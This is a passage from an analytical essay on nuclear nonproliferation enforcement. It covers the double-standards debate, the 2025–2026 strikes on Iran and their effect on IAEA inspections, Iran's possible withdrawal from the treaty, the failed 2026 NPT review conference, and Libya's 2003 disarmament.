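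Porter's comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Board had not yet referred Iran to the Council either, and Iran was building an enrichment plant while South Korea was not. Libya is a better comparison. In March 2004, eight months before the South Korean decision, the Board found Libya in non-compliance, praised it for cooperating and reported it to the Council for information only. The Board could have done the same with South Korea with few drawbacks. It made no finding, so other governments had to guess whether it had been lenient because the breach was small or because South Korea was an American ally.

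However, American allies have not been free to build nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the American pressure described earlier led South Korea to drop a weapons programme in the 1970s, without an attack or a Council vote.

### The charge of double standards

Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, told an Al Jazeera panel in April 2026 that the nuclear powers have failed to disarm and are modernising their arsenals, and that major powers keep close relations with Israel, India and Pakistan (Mousavian, 2026, *NPT has been severely undermined by double standards*). He also complained that Brazil, Argentina, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands enrich uranium without objection while Iran faces demands to stop entirely. In an interview the day before, *NPT is shifting from a rules-based regime toward a more politicized instrument*, he described the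 treaty as increasingly "shaped by power dynamics". Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official on the same panel, argued that Western powers have long shielded Israel's nuclear programme from scrutiny. He called the attacks on Iran's safeguarded plants a major blow to the credibility of the agency's inspections.

Mousavian's point about enrichment is the weakest of these. The Board has found Iran in non-compliance but not the other five, so treating Iran differently can be a response to the violation. His point about disarmament is stronger. A breach of Article VI is hard to prove because the article sets no deadline, but if the five nuclear powers have broken it, they are the largest example of violators too powerful to punish.

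Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, denied applying a double standard to Israel at a press conference on 18 November 2026. He said that Israel is not a party to the treaty, and that there would be a double standard if it were and he treated it differently from Iran (Infobae's *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026)). He added that he would like Israel and every other country to join. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he said such accusations may come from ignorance of the treaty's obligations and the limits of his powers.

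Iran's foreign ministry replied that Grossi was confusing legal status with impartiality. Its spokesman cited the 1995 resolution on the Middle East, which called on every state in the region to join the NPT and accept full safeguards. The United States, Russia and Britain had sponsored it to win Arab support for extending the treaty indefinitely. The spokesman also objected that Grossi "condemns" violence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant but had not condemned those who bombed Iran. This complaint is weak, because the Zaporizhzhia remark, as quoted in Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA's Double Standards*, did not name anyone responsible either.

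Grossi is right about the IAEA, which cannot inspect Israel's reactor at Dimona without Israel's agreement or find a state in breach of a promise the state never made. But Rauf's charge is mainly against governments, and Grossi's reply does not address it. Governments, not the IAEA, exempted India from the suppliers' rules, blocked the 2015 document and chose which states to bomb. Apart from Israel, which bombed Iran together with the United States, those governments belong to the treaty. Three of them sponsored the 1995 resolution and then did little to carry it out.

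The reply also implies, uncomfortably, that a state gains legal protection by staying outside the treaty. Since almost every state is already a member, this matters chiefly for withdrawal. North Korea remains the only member to have announced its withdrawal, as the International Peace Institute (2010) noted when considering whether the withdrawal rules were adequate. If withdrawal cancelled earlier violations, then under Grossi's distinction between members and non-members, a violator could escape the consequences by leaving.

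### Does partial enforcement still deter?

Supporters of partial enforcement can argue that deterrence depends on the risk a particular government faces. Few governments could threaten a city like Seoul in retaliation, so most can infer little about their own chances from the American decision to spare North Korea. North Korea has also suffered heavily from sanctions and isolation. In 2003 Ashton Carter feared that its bomb would lead South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to reconsider their own restraint. More than 20 years later, SIPRI counts nine nuclear-armed states, and none of those three is among them. This is evidence that sparing one violator need not destroy the rule, although all three depend on American protection, which may explain their restraint better than the treaty does.

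On the other side, any government can gain some exemptions from enforcement if it is willing to work for them. It can build missiles that threaten an attacker's allies, or make itself useful to a great power. North Korea has supported Russia's war in Ukraine with troops and weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that geopolitics explains the United States' contrasting treatment of Israel and Iran better than any commitment to nonproliferation does. If governments believe that geopolitics decides how they are treated, they will work on finding protectors when they might otherwise have worked on showing inspectors that they comply.

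Partial enforcement also reduces the goodwill that the regime needs for votes and sanctions. The VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, argued that using nonproliferation to justify force without Security Council approval damages the treaty's credibility, and predicted accusations of double standards at that year's review conference. That conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. But Russia blocked the 2022 document over Ukraine, and Israel's exemption directly explains only the 2015 failure. Failure to agree on a text also does not mean that members have begun to cheat.

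The answer depends largely on whether the enforcer only spares some violators or also chooses its targets because they are its enemies. The table applies the earlier model, again with invented risks, *C* = 10 and *B* = 5.

| State | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*C* | (1 − *p*)*B* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged only on its compliance | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.0 | Comply |
| Friend of the enforcer, or able to retaliate | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.75 | Cheat |
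| Enemy of the enforcer | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Cheat |

Sparing a friend or a dangerous opponent gives that state a reason to cheat, but ordinary states still comply. The enemy cheats despite facing the highest risk of punishment, because complying would not make it much safer. Partial enforcement can therefore deter the states it covers, provided they do not expect to be attacked even if they comply. In this example, the enforcer could bring its enemy back to compliance without ending any exemptions, by convincing it that complying would cut its risk of attack to below 40%.

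## What have the attacks on Iran since June 2025 done to the treaty?

Iran once had the kind of agreement that should keep an enforcer's enemy in compliance. In July 2015 it promised the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and accept closer inspections than the NPT requires. In return it got relief from sanctions imposed over its nuclear program. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but in May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its armed allies.

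Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In 2021 it restricted inspectors' access and started enriching to 60%. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, the level used in weapons, because most of the effort goes into the early stages, when nearly all of the material is the unwanted isotope. A government with a stock of 60% uranium therefore needs only a small plant to enrich it to 90%.

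In June 2025 IAEA head Grossi warned again that Iran's failure to cooperate was preventing independent checks, as UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025) reported. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, but Israel started bombing that day.

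### Two campaigns

The first campaign began two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman, and lasted twelve days. Israel bombed nuclear plants at Natanz and Isfahan and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant dug into a mountain, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Grossi told the Security Council that day that the nonproliferation regime was "on the line" (Grossi 2025, *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*). A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

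Iran's parliament responded to the attacks by passing a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iranian officials also accuse the agency of giving Israel a justification for the bombing, The Jerusalem Post reports. The Board's vote probably helped Israel make its case, but it is unlikely to have caused the attack, because no air force prepares a campaign of that size overnight.

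Britain, France and Germany then used the veto-proof procedure in the 2015 deal to bring back the UN sanctions. They complained to the Security Council in late August 2025, which meant the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. On 19 September the Council declined to extend the relief, and the sanctions took effect again at the end of the month. SpaceWar's *IAEA says Iran nuclear diplomacy at a 'difficult juncture'* (2025) describes the 19 September decision as a vote to reimpose sanctions. Iran, Russia and China wrote to the Council that the sanctions had not returned and that its endorsement of the 2015 deal had expired, according to Rudaw. Britain told the Council that more than 60 IAEA reports over six years had documented Iran's escalation, according to a UN transcript of the debate.

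The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Grossi told the IAEA Board that he had held technical talks with Iran's foreign minister in Geneva on 16 February and attended indirect American–Iranian negotiations the next day (IAEA, 2026). In both years, the attackers struck while Iran was still negotiating, which makes it harder for Iran to believe that negotiating will protect it from another attack.

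Trump said a major reason for the new war was to deny Iran a nuclear weapon, although he insisted that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" its programme. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, gave other explanations, including that Israel was about to attack and Iran would then have retaliated against the United States, and that Iran was building up missiles and drones to shield its nuclear programme. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June 2025. It is hard to call the second war enforcement of the treaty when the attacker's own intelligence chief said this.

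The United States was still at war with Iran in late November 2026. The fighting has also endangered nuclear plants outside Iran. Grossi told the IAEA Board in June that a drone had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power station in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May, and that the station then needed its diesel generators (IAEA, 2026).

### Damage to the programme

Officials disagreed within days about what the June 2025 bombing had achieved. In an early assessment leaked to reporters, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. Grossi thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

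These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Repairing a wrecked industrial plant takes years, but installing a few hundred centrifuges in a hidden workshop could take months if Iran still had the machines. Since Iran had already enriched uranium to 60%, the workshop might be enough to produce weapons-grade material.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In October 2025 Grossi told AP (2025) that Iran did not seem to be enriching, although the agency had detected renewed movement at its nuclear sites. On 27 October 2026 he told the Security Council that the agency had not identified any work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Business Standard, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*).

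Iran's damaged facilities have gone sixteen months without visible repairs, which is longer than the most sceptical forecasts implied and a success for the attackers. It does not prove that Iran was unable to rebuild. A government at war, under blockade and expecting more air strikes has good reason not to repair a plant that satellites photograph every day. Grossi's statement also covers only the damaged facilities, not any small plant that the agency has never seen.

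News reports conflict on how far the 2026 war hit nuclear sites. On 2 March, three days into the war, Grossi said that the agency had no indication that any nuclear facility had been struck, but that Iran's nuclear regulator was not answering, so the agency might not have known. AFP reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that nuclear facilities were hit in the new war as well, and in October Grossi referred to facilities damaged in the attacks of both years. But in November The Times of Israel reported in *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* that there had been no major strikes on Iranian nuclear sites since the twelve-day campaign.

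The most likely way to reconcile these accounts is that the 2026 attacks damaged some nuclear facilities but were much smaller, at those sites, than the 2025 strikes. Iran told the Council that attackers hit safeguarded facilities on 28 February itself, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed this. Either way, the enrichment plants were already out of action, so most of the physical damage to the programme dates from June 2025.

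The bombs did much less damage to the uranium. Iran kept material enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that appears to have escaped destruction, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Before the second war, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site, Murphy reports. By the agency's standard, that would be enough for four weapons if Iran enriched it further.

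Iran has therefore lost most of its known means of enriching uranium but has probably kept much of the uranium it had already enriched. In Iraq in 1981, by contrast, the reactor was the whole danger, and there was no stock of weapon material to hide.

### Damage to the agency's knowledge

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iran's nuclear facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*. They lost access in stages.

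| Period | What inspectors could visit in Iran |
|---|---|
| Until 12 June 2025 | Declared facilities, almost daily |
| Late June 2025 | Nothing: they left because of the danger, and Iran suspended cooperation |
| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Many undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones |
| From the outbreak of war to the end of May 2026 | Nothing |
| June to November 2026 | Only the Bushehr power station |

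The third row shows a partial recovery in inspections. On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. In November Grossi reported that inspectors had returned and worked at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, declared it void after UN sanctions returned, and formally ended it after the Board passed another critical resolution in November. The undamaged facilities stayed open to inspectors until the second war stopped all field inspections in February 2026.

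In June 2026, after the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum of understanding, Grossi said that inspectors would eventually reach the enrichment sites under it, according to Pandey (2026), in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. Five months later they had not, though they had visited Bushehr twice in the three months before the November report. Inspectors can learn little about the main danger there, because Bushehr is a power reactor that runs on Russian fuel and has no enrichment plant.

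Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the agency's figure of 440.9 kg for Iran's most highly enriched uranium is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory. The agency cannot locate that uranium or the 8,599.6 kg of low-enriched uranium that Iran had also accumulated. Inspectors normally aim to check highly enriched uranium about once a month, but by November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for 17 months.

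Inspectors have lost what they call continuity of knowledge. They track nuclear material with seals, cameras and repeated measurements, so each visit only has to confirm what has changed since the last. Once this tracking is interrupted, they must find and measure everything again. Bombing makes this harder, because some material may now lie under rubble or have leaked from broken containers. If Iran one day showed inspectors 400 of the 441 kg and said that the attacks had destroyed the rest, the missing 41 kg would be almost enough for a weapon, and the inspectors might never know whether it had been lost or stolen. Iraq's government created the same kind of doubt in 1991 by destroying weapons without witnesses.

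The most worrying gap in inspectors' knowledge is the Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran has never let them visit it or shown them its design. In its November 2026 report, the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status under safeguards or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is somewhere in the tunnel complex. If so, it may be close to the uranium it would need.

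On 13 November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This finding nearly repeats the wording of paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreement, so the Board could act on it, but it is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still where it had been before the first attack.

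Losing track of Iran's uranium weakens the threat of force against Iran itself. In an invented example, inspectors before June 2025 might have had a 95% chance of noticing if Iran took uranium from a declared store, and Iran might have put the chance that a successful attack would follow at 40%. The chance *p* of being caught and stopped would then be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. After two campaigns, Iran might put the chance of a successful attack following detection at 80%, but if the chance of detection has fallen to 45%, *p* is 0.36, slightly lower than before the attacks.

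The drop in detection may be smaller than this, because Israel and the United States do not depend on the IAEA. Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and the precision of the June 2025 strikes suggests they still had excellent sources. But spies cannot fully replace inspectors, because other governments cannot check what spies report, and after Iraq many would not take an American or Israeli claim on trust.

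### Who is keeping the inspectors out?

At the Board's November 2026 meeting, two groups of governments gave opposite explanations for the loss of inspections. Israel National News describes both statements.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran. In a statement on 19 November, they said that Iran had given the agency no information on its nuclear facilities or material, except those at Bushehr, and that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. They accused Iran of refusing to apply modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. They also cited Grossi's repeated assurance that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

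Iran, Russia and China had blamed the attackers the day before. They said inspections could resume fully only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received credible guarantees against new ones. They cited the visits to Bushehr as evidence that Iran was willing to cooperate. In a separate memorandum, Iran's mission in Vienna complained that it had received no assurance that attackers would not use what inspectors learned.

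The four Western governments have the stronger legal case. The safeguards agreement has no wartime exemption, and Iran's foreign ministry was wrong to claim in September that the non-compliance arose from the attacks. The Board had already found Iran non-compliant over the unexplained uranium traces before the attacks began. Iran had also stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2021, which is why the agency learned of the Isfahan plant so late.

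Iran's account better explains why inspectors cannot see the declared uranium. They could see it until 12 June 2025. They lost access to the bombed sites after the first campaign and to nearly everything else after the second. Iran chose to keep them out, but it probably would not have done so in 2025 without the attacks.

Iran's fear for its stockpile is also reasonable, whatever it plans to do with the uranium. Accounting for the material would mean disclosing its location, which would help a government that wanted to bomb or seize it, and Trump has repeatedly said that he is weighing new strikes. Iran would hide the uranium whether it wanted a bomb or only a bargaining chip, so outsiders cannot learn much about its intentions from the refusal alone.

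Refusing inspections also hurts Iran, since every month of silence strengthens the argument for another attack. Grossi has proposed a compromise in which Iran would accept gradual technical steps that build confidence and lead back to normal inspections. The agency also acknowledged in its November report that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Iran replied that Trump's threats ruled out even talks about inspections. Pauly's assurance dilemma is severe here, because even a sincere promise from Trump might not satisfy Iran after he left the 2015 deal and attacked twice during negotiations.

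The Security Council is unlikely to break the deadlock, because Russia and China can veto its resolutions. In September 2026, only Russia, China and Niger voted against the Board's report to the Council, but Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the report "an exercise in futility". Grossi said in an interview that the consensus behind the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran "is gone", according to Iran Daily's *Global consensus on anti-Iran resolutions at UNSC ‘gone’*. He overstated the earlier consensus, since Brazil and Turkey voted against the 2010 sanctions, but Russia and China voted for them.

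That split predates the attacks. Russia and China opposed the Board's finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. The Western powers did not visibly lose support on the Board after the attacks, winning 19 votes before the first campaign and 23 in September 2026. The Board's membership changes every year, so the increase means little, but the Board did not turn against enforcing safeguards on a state that had been bombed.

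### Will Iran leave the treaty?

Iranian politicians have talked about withdrawal throughout the war. AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* quotes a state television interview from 21 August 2026 with Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei argued that membership of the NPT and the IAEA "does nothing to prevent a U.S. attack" and claimed that Trump had increased the desire for nuclear weapons all over the world. He also said that Iran had done more than any other country to meet its nuclear obligations, which is plainly untrue, but his main point stands without it. In terms of the model, he was telling Iranians that *q*, the risk to a state that complies, is about as high as *p*.

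Formal steps toward withdrawal have been slower than the speeches. On 20 September, eleven days after the Board reported Iran to the Council, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the body that sets parliament's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Other bills were already circulating. On 29 September, Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported that Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker, had said parliament would consider a proposal to leave.

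On 12 November a more senior body, the Assembly of Experts (the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader), called for a review of defence doctrine and asked the government to consider leaving the treaty, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*. The foreign ministry confirmed that the discussion was under way but said Iran was still a member and was meeting its obligations. The next day Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate among Iran's leaders and the public, even though the American midterm results seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now.

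On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said the bills were drafted and registered and members were determined to pass them. But he added that withdrawal "must be" a decision of the state, and that parliament would act urgently once the state had made it, TASS reports.

In his AGSI analysis, Ali Alfoneh asks whether Iran's talk of leaving the treaty is a plan or a bargaining tactic. The evidence so far fits a tactic better. A bill had been before parliament since March, and parliament had not passed it after nearly nine months of war. Officials tend to raise the subject when they want to stop something, such as a vote in Vienna or a threat from Washington. Alfoneh leans towards a plan, because a new book by the former negotiator Hossein Mousavian suggests that Iran's leaders have long considered leaving. The book recounts an April 2019 conversation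 about responding to the American exit from the 2015 deal by suspending Iran's NPT commitments and opening direct talks with Trump.

That conversation took place six years before the first attack, so the idea of withdrawal predates the bombing, but the bombing made it respectable. The complaint in 2019 was that Trump did not accept Iran's right to enrich, and by 2026 officials could also say that the treaty had failed to protect the country.

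Iran has practical reasons to stay in the treaty. Withdrawal takes three months, which would give the United States and Israel clear warning. Iran relies on Russia's veto in the Security Council, and the Kremlin, which calls the treaty a cornerstone of global security, has said it does not want Iran to leave. If it left, Iran would also lose its best legal argument, which is that attackers hit the safeguarded plants of a treaty member. If Iran's government wanted time, staying in the treaty and keeping inspectors at Bushehr might be more useful than leaving.

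This halfway position may be almost as harmful to the treaty as withdrawal. If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would end, and the agency would lose the legal right to ask for what Iran now refuses. While Iran stays, the agency keeps that right but can carry out almost no inspections. The four Western governments warned that the whole inspection system would suffer if states could choose which obligations to fulfil. In September, Press TV's *Iran slams IAEA resolution, warns it facilitates ‘ultimate collapse’ of non-proliferation regime* (2026) reported an Iranian official's opposing warning that the Board's vote itself was helping to bring about that collapse. By late November, no state had left the treaty.

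### The failed review conference

The dispute over Iran came before the treaty's full membership in the spring of 2026, at the five-yearly review conference in New York. On the first day, the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. The conference ended four weeks later, on 22 May, without an agreed document.

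The conference ultimately deadlocked over paragraph 15 of the final draft, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, learned from diplomats that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The sentence was meant to single Iran out and added nothing to its duties under Article II.

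Earlier drafts had dealt with both complaints in long passages on the non-compliance findings, Iran's undeclared nuclear material and the attacks, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Seeking a compromise, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut these passages to one bracketed paragraph. When that failed too, he decided not to put the document forward, so no delegation formally blocked it. The American representative still accused Iran of holding the members hostage. Iran's representative replied that two states with nuclear weapons had attacked a country that obviously had no nuclear activity.

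Viet said that the Iran paragraph was a very important reason for the impasse, but not the only section that caused difficulties. Russia had objected to paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia power station in Ukraine. Viet dropped both, which angered Japan, South Korea and several European states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the conference's failure but adds that the conference might have failed over something else anyway.

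The five nuclear-weapon states also removed almost every specific promise about their own arsenals from the draft. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons had expired in February, and many other members wanted urgent negotiations on a new one, but the final text called only for "constructive dialogue". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, regards this as worse than the quarrel over Iran. That is a fair judgement of the document's value, but the weak text does not explain why the conference failed to adopt it. The United States said it would have joined a consensus on the final draft, and many non-nuclear states were unhappy with the text but not prepared to block it. If the United States and Iran had settled their differences, the members might well have adopted a weak document.

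It is harder to say how much of the failure to blame on the attacks. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed, over Israel and Ukraine, so members were already struggling to agree before the attacks. Without the attacks, Western governments would still have wanted to mention the non-compliance finding and Iran would still have resisted, but the drafters might have found acceptable wording for that single accusation. After the attacks, Iran had an accusation of its own, against a delegation that would not accept any criticism of the strikes. In 1985, by contrast, members agreed on a text that deplored Israel's raid on Iraq.

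The failure has no direct legal effect. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, reminded reporters that every obligation in the treaty remains in force. The final draft kept a general passage on attacks and threats against peaceful nuclear facilities, which suggests that most members still want such a norm, provided it isn't applied to a particular case. But the members could not agree to say that Iran had broken the rules, which would have supported the threat against violators, or that bombing inspected plants was wrong, which would have supported the assurance to everyone else. The next review conference is in 2031.

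## What do other governments conclude from an attack?

Supporters of the strikes on Iran argue mainly that the strikes warn every other government against seeking nuclear weapons. That assumes governments judge a state's threats by what it has done to others in the past. Political scientists have debated this for decades, mostly using the term "reputation for resolve", meaning how willing others believe a state is to risk war for its aims.

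### Do leaders learn from what happened to others?

Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged Britain and France during the crises of the 1930s. He argues that they judged British and French threats by the military balance, believing them while it favoured Britain and France and dismissing them once it favoured Germany. This contradicts the usual view that German leaders should have stopped believing the threats because both countries kept giving way. He found a similar pattern in the Berlin crises of 1958–1962, when American and British officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet power grew, even though the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down. If he is right, other governments can learn little about their own risk from the bombing of Iran, because the stakes and forces would be different in their case.

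Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) object in *Revisiting Reputation* that a crisis is the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation. By then leaders have already used an opponent's record to estimate how much it cares, so they discuss newer information such as troop movements. The record should matter more when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister inferred from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

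To test the idea, they used a dataset of 2,332 threats, shows of force and clashes between countries from 1816 to 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded in a dispute without fighting. They gave yielding full weight in the year after it happened and reduced that weight to zero over ten years. They allowed for military strength, distance, alliances, type of government and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

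| Comparison | Risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year (new challenges over territory only) | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else (new challenges over territory only) | Slightly higher, not statistically significant |
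| No military victory in ten years, against one last year | 50% higher |

The second row matters most here because it shows governments drawing conclusions from a dispute they had no part in. The effect starts from a small base, since the data contain only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide. It may also be partly spurious, because a government in temporary trouble at home might both yield and attract challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, but that would not remove this problem.

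The two rows on territory suggest that governments apply little of what they learn from one kind of dispute to other kinds. Punishing a nuclear violator should therefore make threats against other violators more believable, but have less effect on threats about anything else. A critic of the reputation argument, writing in War on the Rocks, accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

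A government considering a secret weapons programme is usually not in a crisis, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence fits its situation better than Press's does. But they measured whether states challenge a country that has backed down, which is a different act from building a hidden centrifuge plant. They also studied only resolve, so their results do not show whether other governments notice when a powerful state attacks a country that had complied.

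### How Libya gave up its programme

Supporters of force cite Libya more often than any other case. Muammar Qaddafi began Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 1970, the year after he took power, and continued it after the country ratified the NPT in 1975. Pauly's chapter on Libya, *They Will Laugh at Us*, recounts that Qaddafi tried to buy a finished bomb from China, Pakistan and India, which all refused. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists had bombed a Berlin nightclub, American aircraft struck Libya and hit one of Qaddafi's homes. He continued the nuclear programme and hid it better. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology, $100–200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

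Libya had begun secret talks with the United States in May 1999. At the first round it offered to end its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to the chief American negotiator, cited in Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*. The United States wanted to deal first with the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, for which it held Libya responsible. Talks about the weapons started in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, after Qaddafi's son Seif had approached British intelligence. They made little progress for six months.

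American and British agents had meanwhile infiltrated Khan's network. In October they intercepted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto, removed five containers of centrifuge equipment bound for Libya and let the ship sail on. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who didn't know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure publicly. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, stopped him, and intelligence officers took the evidence to Tripoli privately. Seif later said this discretion had reassured his father that the Americans and British were not looking for a pretext to attack.

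| What happened | What Libya did next |
|---|---|
| April 1986: American air strikes | Continued the programme in greater secrecy |
| March–April 2003: invasion of Iraq | Kept talking, but denied having a weapons programme and went on importing equipment |
| October 2003: private evidence from the BBC China | Let in American and British experts within two weeks, but said it only wanted nuclear power |
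| November 2003: a recording of Khan with Libya's nuclear chief, and a friendly message from President Bush | Admitted its aim and handed over designs for a warhead |
| Mid-December 2003: American troops capture Saddam Hussein | Asked to postpone the announcement |
| Days later: Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephones Qaddafi | Announced on 19 December that it would give up the programme |

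### Did the Iraq war cause it?

Libya revealed the most secret parts of its programme in early December, before Saddam was captured, which is evidence against the argument that his capture made Qaddafi give in. Vice-President Dick Cheney implied as much when he said that Qaddafi gave in "five days after we dug Saddam out of his hole", and the Atlantic Council has repeated a version of this argument when discussing Iran. Pauly shows that the pictures of Saddam nearly made Qaddafi pull out. Qaddafi told Blair by telephone that he feared the United States would attack if he admitted to having banned weapons.

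Jentleson and Whytock think the invasion of Iraq had some effect on Qaddafi, but probably less than other factors. American sanctions had cut Libya off from the technology its oilfields relied on, and officials who wanted foreign investment had gained influence since 1998. Libya also asked at every stage whether the United States wanted a new policy or a new government, and American negotiators kept promising that they wanted only a new policy. Pauly goes further, arguing that Libya had believed American threats since 1986, and that Qaddafi gave way in 2003 because he had come to believe he would be safe if he did.

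I think Pauly is right about the last three months, when each Libyan concession followed a reassurance and Libya hesitated after Saddam's capture. But nobody can say whether Qaddafi would have kept negotiating without an American army in Iraq. The 1999 offer is weak evidence that he would have, because Libya ordered the centrifuge plant from Khan more than two years later.

The witnesses also had reasons to slant their accounts. Bush was running for re-election after finding no banned weapons in Iraq, and Libya gave him a success to cite. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer reports that the Libyan officials she interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt humiliated by suggestions that they had feared Saddam's fate.

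Libya is therefore fair evidence that an attack on one country can help to disarm another. But Libya's disarmament also required nine months of private talks, a letter from an American president and a telephone call from a British prime minister. Most governments that see another country attacked feel the fear but receive no such diplomacy.

### What happened to Qaddafi afterwards

The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. That year Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other. But Qaddafi had already complained in November 2004 that Libya had not received a proper reward, and that this gave Iran and North Korea little incentive to follow it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The officials Braut-Hegghammer met felt cheated because the economic revival they expected had not come and they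 had not received the security guarantee they asked for. She also writes that, according to Seif, one of Qaddafi's hardest worries was that without the programme Western powers might one day support an uprising against him.

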